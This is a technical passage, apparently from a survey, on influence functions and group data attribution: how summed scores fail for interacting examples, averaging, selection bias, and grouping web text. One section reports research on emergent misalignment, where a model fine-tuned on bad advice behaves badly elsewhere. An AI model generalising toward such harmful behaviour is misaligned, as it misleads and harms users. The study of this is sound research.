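In linear regression the formula is exact. If h is 0.09, the effect of removing one copy is about 1.1 times its predicted effect (1/0.91). The effect of removing ten copies is 10 times their summed influence (1/(1 − 0.9)).

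These numbers come from a model with a single weight θ, which predicts y as θx. The training data are ten copies of the point x = 3, y = 6 and ten copies of the point x = 1, y = 0. A weight of 2 fits the first ten perfectly, and a weight of 0 fits the other ten perfectly. The least-squares fit to all twenty is 1.8. The query is the weight itself. An example's leverage is its x² divided by the total of x² over the data, so each copy of the first point has leverage 9/100.

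| Removed | Refitted weight | Actual effect | Summed influence | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One copy of (3, 6) | 1.780 | −0.0198 | −0.018 | 1.1 |
| Nine copies | 0.947 | −0.853 | −0.162 | 5.3 |
| All ten copies | 0 | −1.8 | −0.18 | 10 |

More than half of the total effect comes from removing the last copy. Until then, the remaining copies hold the weight up.

Correcting each score individually would hardly help. The exact effect of removing one copy is −0.0198, and ten times that is −0.198, still about nine times smaller than the effect of removing all ten. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) give the ratio of the effect of removing all c copies to that of removing one as c(1 − h)/(1 − ch), which is 91 here. They expect the same behaviour from clusters of examples that are similar but not identical.

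An exact identity for this kind of model, used in *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026), shows why. The fall in the weight after a removal is a fraction. Its numerator is the sum of x times the prediction error over the removed examples, and its denominator is the sum of x² over the remaining examples. Each removed copy adds 1.8 to the numerator. The denominator shrinks from 100 to 10 as the copies are removed, but summed influence treats it as fixed at 100.

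In the earlier model, the error depended only on the share of the data removed because all four numbers had the same leverage, one quarter. When leverages differ, the share removed does not determine the error. Adding a million examples with x = 0 to the present model would not change the table, because they carry no information about θ. The ten copies would then make up only one hundred-thousandth of the data, but their summed influence would still be ten times too small. Similarly, a small topic can have a large error if it is nearly the only source of something the query depends on.

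Examples that are not copies interact through their cross-leverage, which is how much the prediction for one example changes when the label of another changes by one unit. Hu and colleagues show that the effects of removing two examples add exactly if the cross-leverage between them is zero. Otherwise, the joint effect can exceed the sum, as with the copies, or the effects can partly cancel. In one of their examples, removing either of two points raises the query's value, but removing both raises it less than removing the more influential one alone.

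### Summed influence against retraining

If ordinary data behaved like these examples, there would be good reason to distrust every group total. Koh and colleagues tested whether it does on five datasets of between 1,800 and 55,000 training examples, with tasks that included predicting hospital readmissions, filtering spam and telling dogs from fish in photographs. On each dataset they trained a regularised logistic regression, whose loss is convex, so seed noise does not affect the results.

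Koh and colleagues tried to make the approximation fail. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups (somewhat fewer for the handwritten digits), each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Some groups shared a feature value, some were clusters of similar inputs or similar gradients, and some came from a single class. In others, the examples all had a large positive influence, or all had a large negative influence, on the same test example. They also included random groups for comparison. They then retrained the model without each group.

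The Spearman correlation between summed influence and actual effect was between 0.89 and 0.99 in every case, whether the effect was measured on the model's prediction for a test example, its loss on that example or its loss on the removed examples. The sums were often far from the actual effects in size, but they usually had the right sign and were too small.

The sum of the influence scores underestimated the effect of removing a group, but not reliably when the group was harmful, meaning that removing it lowered the test loss. This is probably because a straight line drawn from the current model lies below a convex loss curve. The line therefore predicts too small a rise in loss from removing a helpful group and can predict too large a fall from removing a harmful one.

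Group size may explain part of the high correlation. The largest groups were a hundred times bigger than the smallest, and a larger group tends to have both a larger sum of influence scores and a larger effect. Koh and colleagues reduced this problem by including small groups with high average influence, but correlations among topics of similar size could still be lower.

They also tested groups that arise naturally. In one dataset, short programs called labelling functions had labelled sentences according to whether a chemical causes a disease. The summed influence of each function's examples ranked the functions almost perfectly, with a reported correlation of 1. A function's influence increased with the number of sentences it labelled, but not with its accuracy. Each function could output only one of the two labels, so removing it shifted the balance between the classes. This helped the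 model on one class and hurt it on the other, which a total over all test questions would have hidden.

The other natural groups were 380 crowdworkers who wrote 392,702 sentence pairs for a test of logical inference. Correlations were lower, between 0.77 and 0.86 depending on the test texts. The most prolific worker contributed 35,000 examples, and their total score was negative. These examples helped on fiction but lowered performance on many other genres. But Koh and colleagues report that retraining without them made overall test performance worse, the opposite of what a negative score predicts, so this worker is not a clear case of a sum identifying a harmful source. The model was also crude, a logistic regression on averaged word vectors with 50.4% accuracy on a three-way choice.

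### Why the ranking can fail

Koh and colleagues could not fully explain why the correlations were so high. Their analysis relies on the one-step Newton approximation, which uses the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. This approximation was very accurate on most of their datasets, though less so for hospital readmissions, so comparing it with summed influence shows where the sum is inaccurate.

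Write a for the query's gradient and b for the summed gradients of the group, both rescaled by the Hessian. Let M be a matrix that gives the group's share of the total curvature in each direction. For a query such as a linear model's prediction,

summed influence = aᵀb,

Newton approximation = aᵀ(I − M)⁻¹b.

When the examples are identical copies, M reduces to the single number ch, which gives the formula above. The share differs between directions in a mixed group, and two things can go wrong.

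Different groups need different corrections. The ten copies of (3, 6) have a summed influence of 0.18 in magnitude and an actual effect of 1.8. A set of copies with a summed influence of 0.5 but a total leverage of only 0.1 would have an actual effect of 0.56. Both sums are underestimates, and they rank the two groups in the wrong order. Koh and colleagues built a small dataset with this property by placing repeated points along two perpendicular axes and varying their distances from the origin.

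The summed estimate can also have the wrong sign. Suppose a group's influence is +0.3 through a direction that the rest of the data constrain well, and −0.1 through a direction in which the group supplies 90% of the curvature. The sum is +0.2. The correction multiplies the second part by ten, so the actual effect is 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7. Koh and colleagues produced such reversals with 120 synthetic points by searching for pairs of points, and then a test input, that would make the estimate fail.

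These were adversarial constructions, and the experiments on real data contained nothing so extreme, although the theory allows it. For identical copies, the Newton effect can be anywhere from 1 to 1 + σ/λ times the summed influence, where σ is the largest curvature and λ the strength of regularisation. In the experiments λ was small compared with σ, so this range was wide, yet the groups fell along a narrow curve. Koh and colleagues left open what property of real datasets keeps the corrections similar. Hammoudeh and Lowd summarise the evidence by saying that the summed influence of related examples is generally a lower bound on their joint effect. This is reasonable to expect for groups of similar, helpful examples, but it is not guaranteed.

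### Second-order corrections and neural networks

*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) derives a correction that adds one more term to the approximation and compares the group's average curvature with that of the whole dataset. In linear regression, as Hu and colleagues explain, the exact factor (I − M)⁻¹ equals the infinite sum I + M + M² + …, and ordinary influence includes only the first term. A second-order estimate includes the first two. For the ten copies, the second-order estimate is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 instead of the correct 10, which is still about five times too small. If the group supplied only 20% of the curvature, the estimate would be 1.2 instead of the correct 1.25.

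With logistic regression on handwritten digits, the correction raised the Pearson correlation with retraining by more than 55% when half of the training data was removed. For groups drawn from a single class, the gain was at least 15% at every group size. With a small neural network on the same digits, neither the corrected nor the uncorrected estimates correlated significantly with the actual effects, and both underestimated them. Interaction between examples may not be the only cause, because retraining a network also introduces the differences that Bae and colleagues separated, such as ending up at another solution.

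Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for a different source of error, the curvature of the query. If u is the sum of H⁻¹∇L over the group's members and H_f is the Hessian of the query's loss, their estimate is

(1/n) ∇fᵀu + (1/(2n²)) uᵀH_f u.

The first term is summed influence. The second splits into one contribution for every pair of examples. A pair's contribution is positive when the two examples shift the model in ways that affect the query similarly. In classifiers, similar images with the same label usually have positive contributions and are redundant. Similar images with different labels have negative contributions because together they help the model place the boundary between the classes.

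Heo and colleagues retrained models on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to the image network ResNet-9, and chose groups of similar examples. The rank correlation between summed influence and the retraining results ranged from strong on handwritten digits to nearly zero on the harder combinations. Summed TRAK and TracIn scores did about as well. Adding the pairwise term gave the highest correlation in all six settings, improving it by up to 0.67. Basu and colleagues' correction was unstable. The size of the improvement suggests that interactions between examples caused a good part of summed influence's failure, since a term computed from the same trained model could not have removed training noise.

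The pairwise term does not capture every interaction, because it still uses the additive estimate of how the parameters move. In the example with ten copies, the query is the weight itself, which has no curvature, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at −0.18. For queries that do curve, Koh and colleagues suggest instead adding the estimated parameter shift to the model and measuring the query's loss there. This takes one extra evaluation per group and also relies on the additive estimate.

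### Effects that depend on training order

Guu and colleagues studied interaction during the fine-tuning of language models. Instead of giving each example one score, they fitted a simulator that predicts the query's loss after every training step. If the loss before a step is L, the loss after it is

αL + β,

where α and β depend on the examples in that step's batch. The simulator learns a multiplicative and an additive effect for every training example from records of earlier runs.

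Suppose two examples each halve the loss, which starts at 100. Training on both reduces it to 50 and then 25. The first example appears to reduce the loss by 50 and the second by 25, although they are interchangeable. Leaving out either one would give a final loss of 50, an effect of 25, but leaving out both would give 100, an effect of 75, which is redundancy again. Order can also change the final result. If one example halves the loss and another subtracts 10, the loss ends at 40 when the halving comes first and at 45 when it comes second.

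To test which kind of effect matters, Guu and colleagues compared the full simulator with versions that had only additive or only multiplicative effects. They fine-tuned two language models, T0 and T5, on small tasks in commonsense reasoning and textual inference. For each setting, they trained 32 times on different random selections of examples and kept 10 of those runs for testing. The table shows the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual final losses across test questions.

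| Task and model | Additive | Multiplicative | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COPA, T0 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| COPA, T5 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| COPA, T0, few parameters trained | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| RTE, T0 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| RTE, T5 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| RTE, T0, few parameters trained | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Winogrande, T5 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The full simulator beat the additive one in all seven settings, but it has twice as many adjustable parameters. The multiplicative simulator has no more parameters than the additive one and still beat it in five settings. Results varied widely between runs, so individual rows are uncertain. Ordinary attribution can do worse than the additive simulator, because Guu and colleagues fitted that simulator to observed losses. They tested TracIn scores computed from checkpoints in the two settings with few trained parameters, and these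 scores did much worse than any simulator.

This is good evidence that additive effects are a poor description of fine-tuning on a few dozen to a thousand examples. It is weaker evidence about groups, because the test concerned which questions end with a high loss, not how much the loss changes when a topic is removed from the training data. The simulator also cannot represent the founder example, because it tracks only the current loss. If the first document leaves the loss unchanged, then in the simulator the second has the same effect as it would alone.

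### Finding the most influential subset

When training examples interact, the hundred highest-scoring examples can be quite different from the most influential group of a hundred, though the two would be the same if scores were additive. For instance, an example with an individual effect of 0.05 outranks each of the ten copies, even though the copies have a joint effect of 1.8.

Finding the most influential group by checking every possible one is usually impractical. Konrad and Kuschnig calculate that comparing every group of 10 from 100 examples would take about 200 days at a microsecond per group. Hu and colleagues studied a faster method that removes the example with the highest score, refits the model, recomputes the remaining scores and repeats. In linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network, the groups it found were more influential than those found by ranking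 the examples only once. But the method never restores an example it has removed, so it can miss the most influential group. Konrad and Kuschnig illustrate this with a line fitted to five points. The method first removes the point with the largest individual effect, but the most influential group of three does not contain that point.

Konrad and Kuschnig developed a fast, exact method for finding the k examples whose removal most changes a single regression coefficient. They start with a guess η for the largest possible effect. Each example's score is its contribution to the numerator of the fraction described earlier plus η times its contribution to the curvature. They select the k examples with the highest scores, compute the actual effect of removing them, use that as the new η and repeat until the group stops changing. The curvature term raises the scores of examples whose removal would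 increase the effect of the other removals. The method requires the effect to be a simple fraction, so it does not extend to neural networks.

Hu and colleagues also question the linear datamodelling score. It tests sums of scores, so a method could do well because it suits the additive assumption rather than because it describes the data better. Also, if each subset is a random half of the data, the chance that all ten copies are missing from it is about one in a thousand, so an evaluation with a few hundred subsets would probably never include the removal for which the sum is most wrong.

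### Scoring a group by the information lost

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, give up additive scores altogether. They treat the model's answer to the query as uncertain and score a group by how much the uncertainty grows without it. They approximate the trained network with a Gaussian process, a model that attaches a variance to each prediction, and the score becomes

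½ ln(variance without the group / variance with the group).

In the model with ten copies, and with no prior information about the weight, the variance is proportional to 1 divided by the total of x². Removing one copy gives a score of ½ ln(100/91), or 0.047. Removing all ten gives ½ ln(100/10), or 1.15, more than twice the sum of the ten separate scores. The group score therefore reflects that the copies were substitutes for each other.

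It measures something different from summed influence, though. The variance in this model depends on the inputs and not on the labels, so correct and incorrect labels on the same inputs give the same score. A group's score also has no sign, so it can show that the model relied on a topic for an answer, but not whether the topic made the answer better or worse.

Tailor and colleagues tested their method by removing the examples it selected, retraining the model, and measuring how often it then got a previously correct query wrong. On clothing images, their method beat all the additive methods. On small colour photographs, TRAK was nearly as good, and on a textual inference task with the language model BERT, influence functions with EK-FAC did better when few examples were removed. Their method also found almost all of the poisoned images behind a planted error, with a recall of 1.00 against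 0.06 for EK-FAC influence. But a simple comparison of the network's internal features reached 0.985, so this result does not show that modelling interaction was necessary.

The advantage was clearer when they chose a small training set from scratch. With 500 of the colour photographs, a version of their method that measures the information a group adds gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for random selection, 23.2% for EK-FAC influence and 15.7% for TRAK. The additive methods did poorly largely because they chose too many images from a few classes. Forcing them to choose equally from every class helped a lot, though they remained behind.

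### Selecting data for language models

Heo and colleagues found the same weakness in a larger language model. For each of seven tasks, they selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the selection. One selection used ordinary influence scores, and another added the pairwise term to the same calculation, which lowers the value of an example that resembles those already chosen.

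| Selection | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average of seven tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 46.8 | 63.0 |
| Highest additive scores | 19.4 | 57.3 |
| Scores with pairwise term | 52.7 | 66.9 |

Additive selection performed worse than random selection on six of the seven tasks, though only slightly on some. The likely explanation is redundancy among the chosen examples, since the two influence methods differed only in the pairwise term.

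The experiment added examples from the very top of a ranking, where near-duplicates collect. A topic fixed in advance also contains many documents with middling scores and some whose effects oppose each other, so its total score may be less distorted. Testing this directly would require removing whole topics from a language model's training data, retraining, and comparing the resulting changes with the summed scores. Few such tests have been done on large models, so the high correlations that Koh and colleagues found for logistic regression are not a safe guide to how well topic totals rank topics in large models.

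## What averaging over a group repairs and what it leaves

The usual argument for scoring topics instead of documents is that if single scores are mostly noise, the average of thousands of them should be much less noisy. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, averaged scores over 576 bins of web text because they considered document-level scores too noisy to interpret. Averaging works if the errors in the scores are unrelated to each other, but much less well if documents in the same group tend to have the same error.

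### How fast the error shrinks

Suppose a group has m scores, each with error variance s², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by m². There are m variances of s² and m(m − 1) covariances of r s², so

variance of the mean = s² (r + (1 − r)/m).

If r is 0, the variance is s²/m, which approaches zero as the group grows. If r is positive, the variance never falls below r s². The table gives the standard error, the square root of this variance, for s = 1.

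| Documents in the group | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

A correlation of 0.01 between scores is too small to notice in a plot of individual scores, but it makes the standard error of an average over 10,000 scores about ten times larger than if the scores were independent. The average is then only as precise as one over about 99 independent scores, and adding another 990,000 documents barely improves it.

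Each error can be split into a part that the whole group shares and a part specific to one document. With r = 0.01 and a total standard deviation of 1 for each score's error, the shared part has a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the individual parts to about 0.01 but leaves that of the shared part at 0.1.

An error shared by the entire corpus shifts every topic's average equally, so it doesn't change how the topics rank. The errors that distort the ranking are those that documents share within a topic but not across topics.

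### Noise from training

Averaging seems most likely to help with random variation between training runs. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured this variation in the actual effects of removing training examples. They trained small image classifiers with and without each example, using ten runs and the last five checkpoints of each, and tested whether the average effect differed from zero. For 500 colour photographs, the p-value averaged 0.69 when the initial parameters varied and 0.49 when only the batches varied, so most effects were indistinguishable from noise. On an easier task with three handwritten digits, the corresponding averages were 0.33 and 0.025. Pairs of training and test images with a consistent effect were rare, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs.

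Averaging over documents removes only part of this noise. If a researcher compares many retrained models with one model trained on the full data, any peculiarity of that model enters every measured effect.

Computed scores have the same problem. Every document's score uses the same vector v = H⁻¹∇f, multiplied by the document's own gradient g. If v is wrong by δ because of the seed, the damping or the Hessian approximation, each score is wrong by δᵀg/n and the group's average score by δᵀḡ/n, where ḡ is the group's average gradient. This error disappears only if the gradients average to zero. They do over the whole corpus when training has converged, but documents on one topic tend to push the model in similar directions. Scoring a large group on one model therefore does not replace scoring it over several training runs.

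### Biases that a topic can share

Gradient size is one source of shared bias. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) varies the parameters randomly and scores a training example by the covariance between its loss and the query's loss. Covariance is correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so if losses on legal documents have twice the standard deviation of losses on recipes, legal documents will have twice the average score at the same correlation with the query. Because examples whose loss varies a lot can dominate these scores, the paper also offers a version that uses correlation instead.

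A document with a large gradient moves the model further, so a prediction of the change in loss should include gradient size. But gradient size becomes a source of bias if the reader takes a high score to mean that the document's content is especially relevant to the query.

Document length can have a similar effect. Summing the loss over a document's tokens tends to give long documents larger gradients, while averaging it tends to give short documents larger and noisier ones. Either choice can favour some topics over others, since forum replies are typically much shorter than legal contracts.

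Lexical overlap is harder to remove. Documents that use the same words as the query may get high scores without teaching the model anything it needs for the answer, and a whole topic may share that vocabulary. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier) tests for this with a benchmark of 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, along with paraphrases and "anti-documents" that stay on the same topic but omit the answer. A method that scores the anti-documents as highly as the originals is responding to the topic or the wording. Averaging many such scores would reduce the noise but would not remove the effect of word overlap.

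### Interaction matters more in larger groups

Summing the scores also does nothing to restore interactions, because the sum of ten thousand first-order estimates is still a first-order estimate.

Interactions can become more important as the group grows. If each document has a first-order effect a and each pair adds an interaction κ, the first-order total for m documents is ma, but the pairwise total is about m²κ/2. With a = 1 and κ = 0.00002, the interactions in a group of 100 documents total 0.1, compared with a first-order total of 100. In a group of 10,000, they total 1,000, compared with 10,000. Interactions therefore grow from 0.1% to 10% of the first-order total, while independent noise becomes ten times smaller relative to that total. This assumes that all pairs interact in the same direction, which is plausible for a narrow topic full of similar documents. For a mixed topic, many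 of the pairwise terms would cancel.

A larger group helps with independent noise but may worsen the error from redundancy. A researcher who merges small topics to get narrower error bars may therefore make the summed estimate less accurate.

### Cancellation inside a group

A topic's average influence can be near zero either because none of its documents matters much to the query or because half of them help and half hurt. A developer could ignore the topic in the first case, but in the second might want to split it and keep only the helpful half.

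*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) studies the differences between group members that are hidden when their influence scores are summed. It represents each member as a point, treats the group's estimated effect as the centre of those points, and measures how far they spread around it. For a single query, this measure is half the variance of the members' influence scores.

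They compared this spread with the error of the summed estimate for a logistic regression and two image networks, using 100 random groups per model, each containing 1% of the training data. In all three, groups with more spread tended to have larger errors. They measured error against Bae and colleagues' proximal Bregman response function, so the result does not show how well spread predicts error against retraining. Spread and error may also have a common cause, since a group with a few very large gradients would have more of both.

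Choi and colleagues then divided each group into two clusters of examples with similar estimated effects on the parameters. The clusters' scores still add up to the group's score. In one group of handwritten digits, the two clusters had opposite effects on several classes of test digit. Across 100 groups, the median cosine similarity between the clusters' effects on the ten classes was −0.03, so knowing how one cluster affected the classes gave almost no information about the other cluster's effects.

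Splitting the group into clusters can also improve the estimate. Choi and colleagues kept the direction in which each cluster moves the parameters but adjusted each direction's weight using the curvature of the removed examples' losses. Adjusting two clusters separately explained more of the variation than rescaling the whole group: the median R² rose from 0.891 to 0.945 for the logistic regression and from 0.965 to 0.975 for the larger image network. Clustering the raw gradients worked about as well as the more elaborate method and took 0.3 seconds instead of 59. These groups were random, though, and it is not yet known how much the correction helps with topics in a language model.

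Even a group average far from zero says little about any particular member. Suppose the scores of 10,000 documents on a topic have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the mean is thirty standard errors above zero, so the topic's average score is positive. But if the scores follow a normal distribution, 38% of the documents have negative scores. Some of these are noise and others may be correct, and there is no way to tell which from the average. It would therefore be a mistake to present a document as a cause of the model's answer just because its topic has a positive average score.

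### Groups formed by ranking

The calculations so far assume that the researcher defined the groups by content before looking at the scores. Another common approach is to rank all the examples by score and take the top tenth as a group.

When a group is chosen by score, such as the top tenth of documents, its scores are too high on average, because documents with overestimated scores are more likely to be included and those with underestimated scores are more likely to be left out. Making the group larger by adding more data does not fix this. Groups chosen by content avoid this bias because the error in a document's score does not affect whether it is included.

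The size of the problem depends on how well the scores agree between independent runs. If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, and ρ is the correlation between two runs, then

expected score in a new run = mean + ρ × (first score − mean).

The top tenth of a normal distribution averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. When the researcher recomputes the scores of the same examples, their average should fall to 1.4 if ρ is 0.8, and to 0.35 if ρ is 0.2. Real influence scores are long-tailed, so the numbers will differ, but the top group's average should still fall. The natural precaution is to choose the examples with one set of training runs and report their scores from another.

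A new run reveals only the noise in the scores, not a bias such as a preference for long documents. Hu and colleagues give an example with no noise. In a linear regression, the point with the highest influence score was not the one whose removal changed the prediction most, because another point had greater leverage and the formula underestimated its effect more. They warn that scores can correlate well with actual effects overall and still be misleading about the extremes, which make up a top tenth.

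Selection can also inflate the scores of groups defined by content, because people tend to report the highest-scoring topics. If 576 topics all had the same true average and each estimate had an independent standard error of 0.01, the highest estimate would still be about 0.03 above that average by chance. This distortion is much smaller than the one from selecting individual documents, provided the errors are independent.

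### Literature early, science later

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that group patterns are stable. The study covers 18 training configurations of Pythia, a family of open language models, and PolyPythia, a set of reruns with different seeds. The models have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and each run has 154 public checkpoints.

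Their score has no query. It measures how far an example's update moves the model towards the final parameters θ* of the same run. For an update Δ made at parameters θ, the squared distance to θ* falls by

2Δᵀ(θ* − θ) − ‖Δ‖².

The first term raises the score of updates that point towards the final model, and the second lowers the score of large ones. At each stage of training, Nishida and colleagues sampled 100 examples from each of 26 subject areas and counted how many from each subject scored in the top and bottom 5%.

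In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, science and computing texts made up much of the bottom 5% of influence scores during the first half of training. Later they became less common there and more common in the top 5%, while books and literature became more common in the bottom 5%. Relative influence therefore shifted from literature toward science and computing as training progressed.

Reruns of the same model size gave similar patterns, which agreed much more closely than single scores often do. Changing only the initial parameters made very little difference, and changing the data order made slightly more. The one clear exception was a 410-million-parameter run whose training had failed.

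The crossover is less consistent across model sizes. In the bottom 5%, it appeared in models with 410 million parameters or more. In the 70-million and 160-million models, the share of science and computing at the bottom instead rose towards the end of training, perhaps because small models go through the same phases more slowly. Eleven of the 18 configurations are of these two sizes, so the evidence for the crossover comes mainly from the other seven. The top 5% also varied more with size.

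All 18 configurations share the same shortcuts, so their agreement can't rule out a shared bias. The score assumes plain gradient descent, but the models were trained with an adaptive optimiser. It also uses saved checkpoints in place of the exact parameters at each step. In the smallest model, the Pearson correlation between this approximation and the exact score was 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late, so the early part of the pattern is less certain.

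Text difficulty is another possible explanation. Technical text may score differently because it is hard to predict rather than because of its subject, and averaging by subject cannot separate the two effects. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the hardest-to-predict fifth of examples accounted for about 20% of the normalised contribution early in training and 25% in the middle.

The crossover also depends on the choice of target. Nishida and colleagues did not consistently find it when they used a score similar to TracIn, with the loss on text from one subject as the query. The crossover describes which texts point towards the final parameters, and it does not show that literature teaches a model more of any particular skill early on.

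### Ranking examples of bad advice

There is also evidence that scores for individual examples contain more information than the case for grouping suggests. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied whether all harmful training examples contribute equally to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of harmful data starts to behave badly in unrelated situations.

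They fine-tuned the language model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, and did the same with datasets about cars and education. To measure misalignment, they asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, and had another language model rate the answers from 0 to 9. Answers rated below 3 counted as misaligned. The query for the influence scores combined the gradients of these answers, weighted by how much better or worse each answer was than the average answer to the same question.

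Paulo and colleagues then sorted the examples by score, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a separate model on each. Compared with a model trained on a random tenth, the misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the top group and 20 points lower for the bottom group. The rate tended to fall across the whole ranking, though not at every step, so the scores were informative for more than a few extreme examples.

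They also removed a fifth of the career data and trained on the rest, with 12 combinations of seed and data order for each selection.

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 45% |
| Random fifth | almost unchanged |
| Most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth | almost 55% |

Length and training loss, two of the shared biases, seem unlikely to explain this, because ranking by either produced little or no difference in misalignment. However, the advice consists of short answers in one format, so length may matter far more in a web corpus. The scores may partly measure how strongly an example teaches the narrow task, since models trained on the least influential fifth also learned the bad career advice itself less well, and the most influential examples tended to be more confident and more clearly wrong.

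The scores were fairly stable, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between seeds. Karthikeyan and Søgaard had found almost no correlation for influence functions on handwritten digits. One likely reason for the difference is that every run here started from the same pretrained model. Another is that the query combined 440 answers, which averages out noise in the query. With a correlation of about 0.8, the scores of the top tenth should shrink only moderately in a new run, and retraining confirmed that this group had a real effect.

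The stability did not extend to other models. Correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice and sometimes negative for the other two datasets. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally worked less well than using OLMo's own.

These results are evidence that example-level scores are not just noise. But each tenth is a group of 590 examples, so the experiment shows that the ranking is informative on average, and many individual examples could still be in the wrong place. Testing them one at a time would be impractical. Removing the most influential fifth, 1,180 examples, lowered the misalignment rate by 5 points, or about 0.004 points per example. A single rate measured from 440 sampled answers is uncertain by around 2 points, so detecting the effect of one example would take hundreds of thousands of training runs.

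## Choosing the groups

The choice of groups can determine what an attribution shows. Suppose four documents have scores of 3, 3, −3 and −3, and we split them into two pairs. If the two helpful documents are paired, the group totals are 6 and −6. If each pair has one helpful and one harmful document, both totals are 0 and the data seem not to matter. Grouping documents with similar scores avoids this cancellation. But readers also have to understand the groups, and developers may have to act on them, and these aims often conflict.

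| Grouping | Cost | Can a person read it? | Do groups overlap? | Are scores inside a group similar? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source, author or annotator | Almost none if records exist | Yes | Rarely | Depends on the source |
| Topic and format labels | One pass with a small classifier | Yes | No | Probably somewhat |
| Clusters of text embeddings | One pass with an embedding model | After someone names the clusters | No | Less than in influence clusters |
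| Clusters of gradients or predicted influence | Gradients, or a model that predicts influence | With difficulty | No | Yes |
| Autoencoder features | One pass with a model that has an autoencoder | Usually | Yes | Unknown |

### Source, author and annotator

Grouping by metadata takes the least work, and it is the best choice when someone will act on the metadata itself. For example, a developer deciding whether to renew a newspaper's licence needs a score for that newspaper. Koh and colleagues also grouped examples this way when they scored crowdworkers.

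Metadata is less useful for web text. Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, has no labels for subject area (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *CLIMB*). It does have web addresses, but there are too many sites to treat each one as a group. In a sample of 200 billion tokens, *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) found 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million sites with fewer. A practitioner can report the largest sites separately and pool the rest, but the pool may then contain much of the influence. A single site can also mix news, recipes and reader comments, whose effects may cancel.

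### Topics and formats

Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer to give web pages more useful labels. It has 24 topics, such as Health or Politics, and 24 formats, such as Tutorial or News Article. Each page gets its most prominent topic and its most prominent format, so the 576 combinations do not overlap. Matlin and colleagues used these combinations as their bins.

Labelling a whole corpus with a large language model would be extremely expensive, so Wettig and colleagues had Llama models label a sample of pages. They then trained two classifiers with 140 million parameters to imitate the labels, one for topics and one for formats. The classifiers and the labelled corpus are public, so a practitioner who uses them only needs to run the classifiers on new text.

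The labels are easy to read, but the boundaries between them are partly arbitrary. Health insurance belongs to Finance & Business, and a recipe has the format Tutorial. Mathematics belongs to Science & Technology, so these topics can't show where a model learned mathematics in particular. Wettig and colleagues say that there are many valid ways to divide up the web and that their division is not a ground truth.

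The classifiers agreed with the largest Llama model on the topic of 93.5% of pages and the format of 91.8%. Agreement fell to 87.1% in the worst topic category and 80.5% in the worst format category. These figures only include pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident. That excludes 14% of pages for topics and 21% for formats, so agreement over the whole corpus is probably lower.

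Labelling errors matter most in rare bins. Suppose one page in 2,000 truly belongs in a bin, and the classifier also puts one in 2,000 of all other pages there by mistake. About half of the bin's pages then don't belong in it, even though the classifier is almost always right. Reading a few dozen pages from each bin that appears in the results is a quick way to catch this.

An experiment on data selection gives indirect evidence about how alike the pages in a bin are. Training on pages selected by FineWeb-Edu, a filter for high educational value, raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average benchmark accuracy from 51.6% to 54.2%. Wettig and colleagues then kept the filter's proportions of topics and formats but chose pages at random within each bin, which gave 53.8%, or 84% of the gain. Matching only topics gave 29% of the gain and matching only formats gave 33%, which is a good reason to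 use both.

For another filter, DCLM-fasttext, matching both gave only 35% of the gain. Differences between pages in the same bin therefore mattered much more for this filter. The experiment measured benchmark accuracy rather than influence, but it suggests bins can describe some effects of training data well and others badly.

### Clusters of text embeddings

An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm then divides the documents into k clusters. This method doesn't require categories designed in advance, which Diao and colleagues consider an advantage over WebOrganizer. But someone has to read samples from each cluster to name it, and the name may fit only some of its documents.

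Wettig and colleagues compared 24 embedding clusters with their own topic and format labels, using normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. The clusters scored 0.46 against topics and 0.13 against formats. The results were nearly the same with 576 clusters. Embedding clusters therefore mostly group text by topic, so a cluster about chemistry may contain textbooks, forum posts and product pages.

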